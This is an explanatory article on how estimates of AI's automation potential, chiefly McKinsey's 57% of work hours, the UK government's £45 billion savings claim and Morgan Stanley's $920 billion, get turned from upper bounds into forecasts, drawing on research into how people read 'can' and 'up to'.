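The year comes from the report's separate $2.9 trillion estimate for 2030, which, unlike the 57%, includes an assumption about adoption. Yee and colleagues multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by their pay and by the share of work that employers would have automated by 2030 in the report's midpoint scenario.

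An earlier McKinsey report, *A new future of work*, shows how much difference adoption makes. It estimated that employers in Europe and the United States could automate up to 30% of hours by 2030 in a midpoint scenario. Presenting the 57% as a figure for 2030 nearly doubles that estimate. The technology has improved since, so 30% may now be too low, but McKinsey has not published 57% as its estimate for that year.

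Yee and colleagues wrote that the $2.9 trillion depended on organisations redesigning their workflows around AI, but NTD, HRreview and Robotics and Automation News attached this condition to the automation of more than half of work hours instead. A reader could conclude that a company would automate 57% of its work hours just by reorganising, even though cost and regulation are also obstacles and some of the technology exists only in laboratories.

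NTD reported the figure as "up to $2.9 trillion" in additional economic value, which presents a midpoint as a maximum. The word "additional" is also doubtful, because the sum is the pay for the hours that automation would free up. Yee and colleagues explain that the effect on economic output would depend on how people used those hours, which they left open.

Rewording can also make a figure sound more comforting. Lichtenberg explained the 57% correctly in Fortune, but according to the headline, McKinsey had explained "why AI won't take your job". McKinsey's researchers had said only that employment was more likely to evolve than to shrink. They added that this was not certain, and that whether enough new work would appear was beyond the scope of their research.

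### The follow-up report

McKinsey took up that question in September 2026 in *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), which modelled adoption over the next decade. In its base estimate, automation could reduce demand for labour by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs, while growth in AI-related industries and the wider economy could add more than 40 million. The report estimated that about 11 million workers (range 6 million to 16 million) might need to change occupation.

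Headlines changed these figures too. The headline *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement* (Gonzalez, 2026) turned a possible need to change occupation into displacement and left out the range. *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026) turned "could" into "will" and credited AI with all the new jobs, although McKinsey attributes many of them to an ageing population, rising living standards and infrastructure. *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces* (Catlin, 2026) is by a co-author of the report, but its online description, which a Fortune editor may have written, states that the economy "will have more jobs by 2035", where the report has "is likely to".

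A second "half of work hours" figure is now circulating. The Fortune article *McKinsey* (Estrada, 2026), which covers the follow-up report, says that automation could absorb half of US work hours by 2035. This may be a separate result from a model that includes adoption, rather than the earlier 57% with a date added. Anyone quoting "half of work hours, McKinsey" has to check which report it comes from, because the 2025 figure describes what technology can do now and the 2026 figure describes the next decade.

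The follow-up also gives a rough idea of the difference between hours and jobs. The 11 million workers are about 7% of current employees, which implies a total of roughly 157 million. The equivalent of 36 million jobs is a little under a quarter of that total. So by McKinsey's estimates, automating half of the hours would remove less than a quarter of the demand for workers, before counting any new jobs.

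### Why the wording changes

Some of the change in wording is honest compression. Coelli and Borland had no reason to make the 47% sound more urgent, yet they replaced "some unspecified number of years" with a fixed period. Nearly everyone, McKinsey included, describes the 57% as what AI could do, although McKinsey's "agents" and "robots" include automation that doesn't use AI, a distinction that a headline has no room to explain.

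The need for a short headline can't explain why hours became jobs, though. "AI Could Automate Half of US Work" is exactly as long as eWeek's headline and much closer to the report. Further down, eWeek and HRreview both explained that most of the jobs would change instead of disappearing, so the correct meaning was available to whoever chose the headlines.

The more likely reason is that jobs attract readers. Robotics and Automation News comes close to admitting this when it describes the 40% of jobs as "buried" in McKinsey's analysis, says the figure "will attract political and media attention", and then puts it in a subheading. Still, a few headlines can't show how often newsrooms exaggerate, or whether the reporter, the headline writer or a press officer was responsible.

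Authors gain from attention too. Frey keeps a long list of press coverage on a personal website, and McKinsey advises companies on the kind of reorganisation its report recommends. Neither fact shows that anyone exaggerated on purpose. The evidence against Frey and Osborne is their wording. They mixed disclaimers with predictions and left the disclaimers out of the abstract. McKinsey's researchers were much clearer about the 57%, and most of these articles included their warning in the text, if not in the headline.

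Critics also have a reason to present an estimate as a forecast, because a bold forecast is easier to refute than a hedged estimate. ITIF puts "47 percent of jobs will be destroyed" in quotation marks, as if quoting the study, but Frey and Osborne never wrote that. A reader should therefore check the original study even when an article sets out to debunk it.

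## How readers understand "can", "could" and "up to"

Most articles about McKinsey's 57% figure kept the word "could", and most repeated the warning that the figure was not a forecast of job losses. Readers may still have expected something close to 57%. In experiments, words such as "can" and "up to" lower people's expectations much less than a careful writer would hope.

### A window advert with and without "up to"

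Hastak and Murphy (2012), in *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim*, tested the phrase "up to" for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which expects advertisers to have proof for such claims. Interviewers in shopping malls in five parts of the country showed 360 homeowners one of three versions of a print advert, chosen at random. The first had the slogan "Proven to save up to 47% on your heating and cooling bills!" The second left out "up to". The third kept it and added a boxed note at the bottom giving the average owner's saving as about 25%.

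The interviewers took the advert back before asking any questions. They dropped 16 people who couldn't identify the product, which left about 115 for each version.

| Answer | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%" with the 25% note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled a saving of 47%, without "up to" | 45.6% | 58.3% | 36.5% |
| Recalled a saving of "up to 47%" | 26.3% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Thought at least half of owners would save about 47% | 43.0% | 45.2% | 42.6% |
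| Thought all or almost all owners would | 26.3% | 23.5% | 13.0% |
| Expected an average saving of 45% to 50% | 40.4% | 39.1% | 26.1% |
| Expected an average saving of 25% | 6.2% | 6.9% | 26.1% |
| Mean of the savings people expected | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

Of the people who saw "up to 47%", 45.6% later remembered it as "47%", and 26.3% remembered the "up to". Of those who saw "47%", 8.7% remembered an "up to" that wasn't there, perhaps because they expect the phrase in adverts.

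The words "up to" made almost no difference to the savings people expected. Both groups expected about ten points less than the slogan's 47%, and those who saw "up to" expected only slightly less than those who saw a flat 47%. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The difference in recall (45.6% against 58.3%) may be a sign of one, but it was not statistically significant.

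With the note about the average, about four times as many people expected a saving of 25%, fewer expected 45% to 50%, and half as many thought that all or almost all owners would save about 47%. But the mean hardly changed. Since more people answered 25%, the remaining answers must have been higher than in the group without the note, and a few high guesses can cause that in a group of 115. The note also made no difference to the share who thought at least half of owners would save about 47%. That is possible with an average of 25% if the other half save 3%, but few people answering in a shopping mall are likely to have calculated this.

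One reason for the weak effect is that most people missed the note. Only 30 of the 115 remembered both that it was there and that it mentioned 25%. But 43% of those 30 still thought the advert implied that half or more of owners could expect to save about 47%. Among the others, the share who thought so was only slightly higher, at 47%.

Readers of AI estimates often get a weaker correction than this. McKinsey's disclaimer rules out one interpretation of the 57% but, unlike the window note, doesn't give an expected figure to use instead. However, the word "proven" may have made the window claim sound firmer than a "could" in a consultancy's report.

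Anchoring may be part of the explanation. People's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even if they know it isn't the answer. Someone who starts at 47% and subtracts a little for salesmanship will end up well above 25%. A reader who discounted McKinsey's 57% in the same proportion as the homeowners would still expect about 45%. The window study can't establish anchoring, though, because no group saw an advert without a number. Some people may instead have believed that 47% was typical.

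### What speakers mean by "can", and what listeners expect

Psychologists in Norway and Britain have studied how speakers use such words as well as how readers understand them. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a talk about this research, Teigen (2025) recalled telling a class of students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and a top prize of $1,000. Asked to complete the sentence "It is possible to win …", 80% of the students wrote $1,000. They then completed "It is almost impossible to win …" and wrote $1,000 again. Both sentences are true, but "possible" had led the students to name the biggest prize even though the chance of winning it was only 1 in 1,000.

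People often use "can" to describe the highest value in a range. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, gave participants test results for laptop batteries that had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Participants typically wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it *can* last 3.5. In a similar experiment, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, found that about three-quarters of participants chose the highest value to complete a sentence about what was possible. When participants could add a modifier, 72% to 80% chose "up to". The psychologists call this tendency to describe the highest value as possible the extremity effect.

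Very few batteries last that long. In these experiments the top value usually has a frequency of 5% to 10%. But when Juanchich and colleagues told 43 Norwegian students that it was "possible" for a battery to last three hours, the students thought the speaker had a probability of about 53% in mind. A speaker who has seen the whole range uses "can" to pick out the top of it. Listeners who get only that one number use the word to judge how likely it is. *It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) reports the same pattern in climate forecasts with "could", "may" and "possible", in both English and Norwegian.

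The same person can call an unlikely outcome "possible" and then overestimate its probability. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) cites an experiment in which participants looked at a graph of sea-level projections and chose 45 cm as a rise that was "possible". Only 10% of the projections showed that rise, but the participants then gave it a 50% chance.

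The original paper, Juanchich and Sirota's *How much will the sea level rise?*, reports less clear-cut results, because many participants chose a value from the middle of the range. In an experiment with US adults, the rises that participants called "possible" appeared in an average of 25% of the projections, and participants judged these rises 58% likely on average. Among psychology students in London, the averages were 16% and 49%.

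Some of that gap may come from how people understood the sentence. If "a rise of 14 inches" means "14 inches or more", the US participants' choices had an average chance of about 50%, close to the 58% they gave. That reading can't explain the answers of anyone who chose the top of the range, since no projection was higher. It would also be wrong for an upper-bound estimate, which means "this much or less".

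Juanchich and Sirota tried to fix the problem by adding numbers, as in "It is possible (probability between 33% and 66%)". Among the US adults, this cut the share who chose an extreme value from 47% to 3% and nearly halved the gap between frequency and perceived chance, but the gap didn't shrink among the London students.

Speakers also choose numbers to suit their listeners. In another experiment that Juanchich and colleagues cite, people advising a landlord quoted the highest rent a flat could fetch, and people advising someone looking for a flat mostly quoted the lowest. A vendor trying to sell software to the letting office in the earlier example has an obvious reason to mention the 60 hours of work the software could do and leave out the five hours it would save.

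Filkukova and Teigen (2012), in *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, found that consumers were generally more persuaded by a statement that a product "can" have a benefit than by a figure for how often it does. For side effects, "can" was less discouraging than the matching figure. If this carries over to AI, a company would make the benefits more attractive by saying what AI "can" do, while a warning that AI "can" destroy jobs might worry people less than a percentage would.

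### People left to themselves predict the middle

The extremity effect depends on particular words. Juanchich and colleagues showed 114 British adults the battery results and a similar set for jeans that shrink in the wash, and let them choose both the number and the expression of probability in their predictions. Only 15% of the usable predictions were about an extreme value. Most people predicted the most common outcome and called it "likely" or "expected". Three follow-up experiments, in which participants chose from lists, gave similar results.

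This evidence is limited. The sentence to complete began with "It is", so answers could not use "can" or "will", and the researchers had to discard more than a quarter of the answers because they made no sense. Still, it suggests that someone given a "could" figure can simply ask the analyst, "What do you expect?", and will probably get a number nearer the middle of the range.

A middle value can mislead too. Participants thought their chosen battery life was 64% likely, on average, when only about 30% of the batteries had lasted that long. So people seem to overestimate the chance of any single number, especially an extreme one. When participants could give a range instead, about a third chose the whole range, from lowest to highest, and underestimated its chance by 12 to 14 points.

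In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) found that people judged a forecast range for a flood or an eruption to be accurate if the outcome fell anywhere inside it, largely regardless of how close the outcome was to the most likely value. A forecaster can therefore look accurate by publishing a very wide range.

Few people read a prediction as an upper limit. When Juanchich and colleagues asked 91 people what someone meant by saying a battery would "likely" last 2.5 hours, 70% chose "about 2.5 hours", 21% chose "at least" and 9% chose "at most". In the question about jeans, 84% chose "about". Because these questions used "likely" instead of "can" or "up to", the window study is a better guide to how people treat an explicit maximum.

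In a final experiment, 93 people ranked three statements about the batteries and three about the jeans. They found "up to 3.5 hours" more interesting than "2.5 hours on average", and they also found the maximum more interesting for the jeans. They ranked the average as more useful for both products, but the difference was statistically significant only for the jeans. An editor who wants clicks therefore has a reason to prefer the maximum in a headline, even if the average would be slightly more useful to a buyer.

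Replacing "could" with "unlikely" can cause the opposite error. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* found that negative phrases drew attention to the outcome not happening, even though they conveyed about the same probability as positive ones. Negative phrases also made people more likely to infer that scientists disagreed. Teigen recommends "a low probability" instead, because people tend to disregard an event that someone has called unlikely. A government adviser who wants ministers to prepare for very rapid automation would do better to write that it has a low probability than that it is unlikely.

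### Officials, investors and AI figures

Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from using "can" for extreme values. In *Entirely possible overruns*, Teigen, Andersen and colleagues (2019) showed a graph of a highway's possible costs to employees of a large construction company, students and judges. These participants regularly used "can" and "entirely possible" for unlikely costs at or near the top of the range. None of them had a stake in the project, so the study doesn't show what people do when their own budget is at risk. There is still good reason to expect fewer mistakes from treasury officials and fund managers than from shoppers earning $5 for an interview, who have little reason to study an advert. Officials and managers have more time, often have staff to check the details, and may have to answer for the decision later.

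There is less evidence on how professionals understand these words when someone else uses them. An official who reads the methods section will probably understand them better than the homeowners did, but one who sees the number in a briefing or news story is in much the same position as the homeowners and may never see the qualifier.

*COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts* randomly assigned policymakers to see one of three presentations of the uncertainty in temperature forecasts, and asked for their own probabilities. Researchers could run a similar test for AI by showing officials the 57% with "could", without it, or next to an expected figure, and asking each group how much work they think AI will be doing in 2030.

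The closest experiments on automation tested whether a figure changes people's views, not how they read its wording. Lergetporer and co-authors told randomly chosen survey respondents how automatable their occupation was. This made them more concerned about their professional future, and they expected more change at work. They were also more willing to take further training, by about five percentage points among those in highly automatable occupations. So they took a figure about what machines could do as information about their own careers, though wanting more training is sensible even if the jobs survive. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, gave US workers job-loss probabilities for their occupations, which changed how much taxation and government support the workers wanted.

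A different kind of figure can reduce worry. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany, most of whom saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment. They told some respondents about research that had found no net effect of automation on employment. On average this reduced their concerns, but responses varied with what people already believed about the future of work, and the effects on policy preferences sometimes went in opposite directions. A politician can therefore raise or lower public worry by choosing which accurate figure to quote.

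## Taking apart a savings claim: the UK government's £45 billion

In January 2025, British ministers began quoting a saving from technology of over £45 billion a year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimates that "unrealised savings and productivity benefits" of that size "could be achieved through full potential digitisation of public sector services". This scenario assumes full adoption, which is demanding because the review also found that 47% of central government services and 45% of NHS services still had no digital route.

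Much of what followed is on the public record. Ministers answered questions about the method, and the Treasury had to decide whether to count the savings. A think tank had already built a similar estimate from some of the same material.

### How the sum adds up

When a member of the House of Lords asked how the £45 billion was calculated, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's answer, *Electronic Government* (2025), divided the total between three "levers".

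| Lever | Benefit a year | Where the benefit would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Automating routine tasks | £36 billion | Staff spend less time on each piece of work |
| Moving services online | £4 billion | A web form costs less to handle than a call or a letter |
| Digital compliance checks | £6 billion | The state loses less to fraud and error |

The three add up to £46 billion, which fits "over £45 billion". The idea behind the £4 billion is old. The UK government's *Government Digital Strategy* of 2012 said online transactions were up to 20 times cheaper than phone calls and 50 times cheaper than meetings in person, and concluded that the government "could save" £1.7 billion to £1.8 billion a year.

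The £36 billion makes up most of the total. According to a minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), analysts used Civil Service data to examine 350,000 roles. They estimated how much productivity would rise if technology automated or assisted routine tasks in those roles, then scaled the result to the wider public sector workforce.

POLITICO obtained some of the underlying ratings through freedom of information requests. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports that officials classed 62% of the work of administrative assistants, the most junior grade, as routine, compared with 48% for executive officers and 43% and 23% for the two grades above them. The government then treated routine work as work that AI could automate, a further step beyond the task ratings described earlier. The ratings could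 therefore overstate or understate what AI can do. Opening the post would count as automatable because it is routine, though a chatbot can't do it, while drafting a briefing for a minister would not, though a language model can do much of it.

Scaling up adds a bigger uncertainty, because a nurse or a teaching assistant spends the day very differently from an official in a tax office, and the share of routine work measured for the official may not apply to either of them. Accounts differ on whose work the analysts studied. The two ministerial answers mention only the Civil Service, while Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes an analysis of central government, the NHS and the police. If Computer Weekly's account is right, the extrapolation is less uncertain.

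### What the method letter admits

Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, explained the method in a letter of 10 April 2025 to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The left column of the table lists her main points, as Computer Weekly reported them.

| Point in the letter | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The estimate scales up internal work by the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a government technology unit | Most of the total depends on how well the scaling fits other public workers |
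| AI could cut "baseline spend" by 31% by streamlining services | This assumes that time saved on tasks turns into lower spending |
| £36 billion is the conservative estimate of the productivity gain, and the upper bound is £72 billion | The published total comes from the bottom of a wide range |
| The benefits have no "specific timeframe" and should arrive "over the long term" | No result in any particular year could prove the estimate wrong |
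| The projects need substantial investment, and departments still have to work out how much | The £45 billion is a gross figure, with no costs subtracted |
| Officials are still strengthening the method and intend to publish peer-reviewed findings | The number was provisional when ministers announced it |

The range probably explains why the original review gives the benefit as 4% to 7% of public spending, even though it gives only one sum of money. The three levers total £46 billion if productivity contributes £36 billion, and £82 billion if it contributes £72 billion. If £46 billion is 4% of public spending, then £82 billion is about 7%.

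The "conservative" £36 billion is a cautious estimate of the *most* that digitisation could achieve, though it is easy to misread as a minimum for what will happen. It is also exactly half the upper bound, so the analysts may simply have halved that figure to be safe.

Two weeks before the letter, Onwurah's committee had put the question to Laura Gilbert, who used to run the government's AI incubator. Gilbert called the method "perfectly good" but also "a guess", because the savings are so hard to measure. Gilbert said some of the money would come from easy gains that don't involve old computer systems, but much of the rest would come from a "long tail" of projects that might take a year and a half to save 1%, using people who could have been doing something else. Gilbert didn't expect anyone would ever announce that the government had "done the £45bn". Gilbert was not a hostile witness and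 still worked for the department one day a week, according to the record of the hearing in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of government* (2025).

### Why other estimates came to £40 billion and £4.8 billion

The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI*, written with the AI company Faculty, gives a saving of £40 billion a year from AI alone. Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector*, an article from a group that campaigns on how organisations use data, reconstructs the arithmetic:

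1. The public sector spends £176 billion a year on staff.
2. The CDDO had found that AI could automate about "a third of tasks".
3. A third of £176 billion is about £58 billion.
4. Subtracting the cost of developing the technology leaves about £40 billion.

The third step assumes that a third of the tasks account for a third of the pay. That holds only if the automatable tasks take as long as the others and the people who do them earn as much. The savings also require the government to stop paying for the hours it no longer needs. Unlike the government, the institute subtracted costs.

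The £40 billion and £45 billion estimates aren't independent, although they nearly agree. Both trace back to the CDDO, and the 31% in Clark's letter is suspiciously close to "a third". They also cover different things. The government's total includes savings from cutting fraud, putting forms online and simplifying procedures, which needs no AI.

The £4.8 billion figure comes from an answer to a parliamentary question and covers only the civil service. That is roughly £9,200 for each of about 520,000 civil servants. The £36 billion figure is 7.5 times as large, mainly because it covers many more people. If both figures come from the same analysis, which seems likely but isn't certain, about £31 billion of the £36 billion is attributed to workers outside the civil service.

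A calculation that starts from individual transactions gives a far smaller number. Connected by Data cites research by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, which counted about 143 million complex, repetitive government transactions a year and rated 84% of them as highly automatable. Saving one minute on each of the automatable transactions would free about 1,200 years of staff time, worth £29 million at a junior salary of £24,000. To reach £4.8 billion from these transactions alone, AI would have to save about two and three-quarter hours on each one. This doesn't refute the larger estimate, because civil servants do plenty of other work and AI could well save more than a minute per transaction. But the estimate depends heavily on an assumption about time saved that the headline leaves out.

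### From "could be achieved" to a missing line in the budget

*Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* (Dunton, 2025) reports that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, launched the review by calling the £45 billion a "jackpot for the public sector if we get technology adoption right". The word suits an upper-bound estimate quite well, because a jackpot is the top prize, and Kyle kept the condition. But on the same day, the business technology site Verdict wrote that the changes could save "up to £45bn", where officials had written "over", so its readers would have taken the bottom of the government's range for the top.

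Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave a speech on 13 March about making the state more efficient. Out-Law's *AI ‘mantra’ to drive UK government ‘digitalisation’* reports that the speech set a new rule for officials, under which nobody should spend time on a task that digital technology or AI could do better and faster. By the end of the month, UKTN's *Can AI really save 45bn from the state* (2025) was asking whether Starmer could find the £45 billion that the government had promised, although the review had not worded the figure as a promise.

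Ministers changed the wording too. In June, Clark told Parliament that the analysis had identified "up to £45 billion", two months after signing a letter that described the productivity part as the low estimate (*Digital Technology*, 2025). In September, Narayan credited the whole £36 billion to "using AI to simplify and automate", although the original review had listed process simplification separately from AI. Richard Pope, a former civil servant who helped build the government's website, had already told Onwurah's committee that AI had become "synonymous with savings", even though better design and ordinary digital services could provide some of those savings.

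The government would have included the £45 billion in its spending plans if it had expected the money soon. In April, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the official forecasts included the figure. Livermore replied for the Treasury in *Electronic Government* (2025) that it represented "long-term potential benefits", and that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent forecaster, makes its own judgments. In June, an MP asked why the £45 billion was missing from the 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. Darren Jones, the Treasury minister responsible, answered in *Public Sector* (2025) that it was "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits". Departments would instead have to find savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028–29.

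The Treasury had good reason to keep the two separate. The Office for Value for Money (2025), a Treasury unit that helped set the targets, quoted a warning that competition for money encourages officials to exaggerate, and that there was little sign of anyone following up "promised efficiencies". It therefore asked departments for plans they could publish.

The savings in those plans are much smaller. In the UK government's *Efficiency delivery plans supplementary document*, yearly efficiencies after subtracting investment rise from £4.8 billion to £9.1 billion and then £13.8 billion. (The first figure is unrelated to the £4.8 billion for the civil service.) The last figure is 4.0% of a £348 billion baseline, and about two-thirds of it is due to come from health. Even there, according to the UK government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans*, officials were still refining the details of delivery.

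The 4.0% and the review's 4% to 7% are percentages of different totals, so the 4.0% isn't equivalent to the bottom of the review's range. The review's total is all public spending, which is more than three times as large. The planned efficiencies are worth less than a third of the £45 billion and can come from any source, including better purchasing.

The 5% target is broader still, because it also counts savings. When an MP asked whether scrapping a programme would count as a saving, Jones (2025) confirmed in *Public Expenditure* that it would. A department could therefore move towards its target by doing less, without any new technology.

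### When saved time becomes money

The £45 billion includes both cashable savings and benefits that free staff time or improve a service without reducing spending. The department told Parliament that it expected "a sizable proportion" to be cashable, but gave no percentage.

The £6 billion from fraud and error is the easiest part to turn into cash, since the government keeps any money it avoids overpaying in benefits. Connected by Data gives recent figures of £9.7 billion for benefit overpayments and £39.8 billion for unpaid tax. Saving £6 billion would mean recovering or preventing about an eighth of that £49.5 billion total, which sounds ambitious but possible. However, automated checks can also accuse innocent people, as happened in Australia's "robodebt" scandal.

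Turning the £36 billion into cash is harder. Fudzilla's *UK’s £45bn AI savings claim torn to shreds in parliament* (2025) reported that Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told MPs in October 2025 that £45 billion was a "huge amount" because most government spending goes on salaries or infrastructure. To save money on salaries, the government has to employ fewer people, pay them less, or avoid hiring people it would otherwise have needed.

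Connected by Data argues that much of the public sector won't do this. A service with a long queue will use the extra time to shorten the queue, and a policy team that finishes its research sooner will do more research. Public bodies can cut jobs where demand is steady and staff already meet it, such as in answering calls or entering data from paper forms. Shorter queues also sometimes save cash, because the state pays to hold defendants in prison before trial and to keep elderly patients in hospital while they wait for social care.

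Large cuts in clerical work are possible, since Britain has already made some. Between 2010 and 2024 the benefits department cut more than 36,000 of its most junior officials, or 63%, and the tax authority cut more than 23,000, or 59%. Connected by Data suspects that these cuts used up the easy gains and that the remaining work will cost more to digitise. That suspicion was reasonable for web forms and call centres, but it is weaker for AI that can read letters and draft replies, because the earlier cuts didn't use such AI.

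The civil service grew by 1% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, to 520,440 people, according to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026). Nobody had said the savings would arrive that year, and staff numbers might have grown faster without new technology. But a cashable saving from automating routine work should eventually show up in the pay bill.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

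The government's best-known evidence on time saved comes from a trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. Based on what staff reported, it saved 26 minutes per person per day. Clark cited the study in the same answer as the "up to £45 billion" figure.

In a working day of 7 hours 24 minutes, 26 minutes is about 6%, so seventeen people would have to save that much to free up the equivalent of one full-time job. Because the time is spread across seventeen people, a manager can turn it into a saving for the Treasury only if one of them leaves and the others absorb the work. If every public employee saved 26 minutes a day, the time would be worth about £10 billion a year at the £176 billion pay bill, before the cost of licences and training. That is well below £36 billion, so the trial can't serve as evidence for the larger figure.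 The larger figure is still possible, because it assumes a complete overhaul of services, while the trial tested one early assistant.

In March 2026 Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, wrote to the head of the Cabinet Office about the "curiously specific" figure of 26 minutes. In the letter, *AI efficiencies* (House of Commons, 2026), he asked how officials had calculated it, which tasks they had analysed and whether they had left any groups out. He presumed that staff had reported the savings themselves and warned that the average might not represent the time people actually saved.

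The more important questions in Clifton-Brown's letter were how time savings would turn into benefits for the public sector, and whether those benefits would outweigh the cost of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security. Since a survey of users can't answer these questions, a department would have to count its output, such as claims decided or letters answered, in teams with the assistant and similar teams without it, and check that quality hadn't fallen.

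Many departments would struggle to convert the result into money. The National Audit Office's *Government services cost summary* (2025) found that the government lacks reliable information on what its services cost, which makes savings harder to find and achieve. A department that doesn't know what it costs to process a claim today can't later show that the cost has fallen.

Microsoft, which sells Copilot, presented the trial's findings alongside an Alan Turing Institute estimate that AI could support "up to 41%" of public sector tasks. The trial recorded what people said the tool had saved them, while the Institute estimated how much work AI might help with, so a reader shouldn't take either figure as confirming the other.

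### The government's case, and the committee's

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made its best argument for publishing the figure in *Electronic Government*, a written answer of May 2025. In it, ministers describe the estimate as a way to "highlight the value at stake", not as a plan for any organisation. Each project would still need its own appraisal of costs and benefits under the Treasury's usual rules.

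This argument has some merit. A government can't know the cost of thousands of projects before it has designed them, and if it waited for all the business cases, it might never start. An estimate of the total can show that the subject deserves a minister's time, and the split between the levers suggests where to look first. The National Audit Office, which is independent of government, has also spoken of annual savings worth "tens of billions of pounds" from better public sector productivity if the government leads the work well and stays committed to it. The Treasury kept the £45 billion out of its budgets, as it should with an upper-bound estimate.

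But by the same argument, officials could have printed the conditions beside the number in January. The review's executive summary gives no date, cost or cashable share for the savings. Clark disclosed the wider range and admitted that there was no timeframe only after MPs had started asking, when the "jackpot" had been in the news for nearly three months.

*Rewiring the state* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, June 2026) listed "hype" as one of four barriers to digital government, citing the "supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving" as its example. The MPs argued that such projections weaken the government's own case, "confuse and demoralise civil servants" and teach people that optimism is rewarded more than achievement. The last charge is the most serious, and it fits the warning about exaggerated bids that the Office for Value for Money had quoted a year earlier.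 The committee's description of the figure is slightly inaccurate, since £6 billion of it comes from fraud and error and isn't a productivity saving.

Optimism about productivity can also do harm even when the Treasury never budgets for the headline sum. Civil Service World's *Promising to do more with less has obvious attractions* explains that the 2025 Spending Review gave many departments tight budgets while ministers promised better services, and large productivity gains are supposed to make up the difference. If the gains don't come, hospitals and courts will still have to manage on those budgets.

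The government's reply focused on other recommendations, judging by the account in the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (22 October 2026). Ministers agreed to write a strategy to reduce dependence on a few large suppliers and to produce an action plan on outdated computer systems by the end of 2026. They declined to publish each department's yearly digital spending because their financial systems can't produce the figures, but promised to consider improvements "over time". The 2025 review had put that spending at £26 billion a year, but only after a special survey of 120 organisations. Without regular figures, the government can't work out how much of any future saving is left after paying for the technology.

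The department that produced the estimate is also being abolished. The government announced this in July 2026, after Andy Burnham became prime minister, and divided the department's work among three others (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026). One of those three will have to take over tracking the £45 billion if anyone is to report how much of it is saved.

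## Reading full-adoption values and market sizes in investor material

The Treasury could leave the £45 billion out of its budgets until someone showed how it would be achieved, but anyone buying a share has to judge a company's future now, because today's price depends on what investors think the company will earn over the next ten or twenty years. Investors mostly see upper-bound estimates in two forms. Banks publish the yearly benefit that companies would get from full adoption, and companies that want to sell shares publish a total addressable market (TAM), their largest possible yearly revenue.

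### Morgan Stanley's $920 billion

In August 2025 the US investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that full adoption of AI could bring companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, $920 billion a year in benefits. Morgan Stanley's *AI Could Affect 90% of Occupations* (2025) attributes $490 billion of this to AI agents and $430 billion to AI in physical form, such as humanoid robots. Nearly half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on new machines as well as new software.

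The bank was more careful than the British government in one respect, because it subtracted the estimated cost of putting the technology in place (Axios, *AI could save firms nearly $1 trillion a year, study finds*). Lichtenberg (2025), in *The AI revolution will cut nearly $1 trillion a year*, reports that the remaining sum equals 41% of what these companies spend on pay and about 28% of the pretax profits expected for 2026.

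The benefit includes more than cuts in spending. Stephen Byrd, who leads the bank's thematic research, told Axios that some companies would reduce their headcount, while others would move employees to work that brings in more revenue. Like the freed hours in the letting office, those employees' time turns into profit only if they find work that customers will pay for.

Byrd said the results would "likely take many years" and saw a "significant risk" that some companies would not reach full adoption. But in the same statement Byrd said the value could rise "above our forecasts" if AI kept improving rapidly, and the bank called the benefits "projected" in its summary. Morgan Stanley gave no date or probability for full adoption, so the $920 billion isn't a forecast, but journalists who treated it as one were following the bank's own wording.

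Sriram's Reuters market note, *AI set to add up to $16 trillion to S&P 500*, mentions the time needed for full adoption only in its last paragraph. The headline of Lichtenberg's Fortune article uses "will cut", although the article reports the bank's warnings and adds that adoption could take decades. The article ends by suggesting that the savings could be a powerful driver of profits in the second half of this decade.

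Axios kept the word "could" but made a misleading comparison. It said the $364 billion that four big technology companies were ready to spend on AI in 2025 looked "measly" next to $920 billion in yearly savings. But the savings might come many years after the spending. Most of them would also go to other companies, so the four might not earn their money back even if the savings reached the full $920 billion.

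### What a ten-year wait does to the value

Morgan Stanley converted the $920 billion a year into $13 trillion to $16 trillion of extra market value, or about $14 to $17 of share value for each dollar of yearly benefit. Profits would rise by about 28% and market value by 24% to 29%, so the bank in effect assumed that investors would keep paying about the same price for each dollar of profit.

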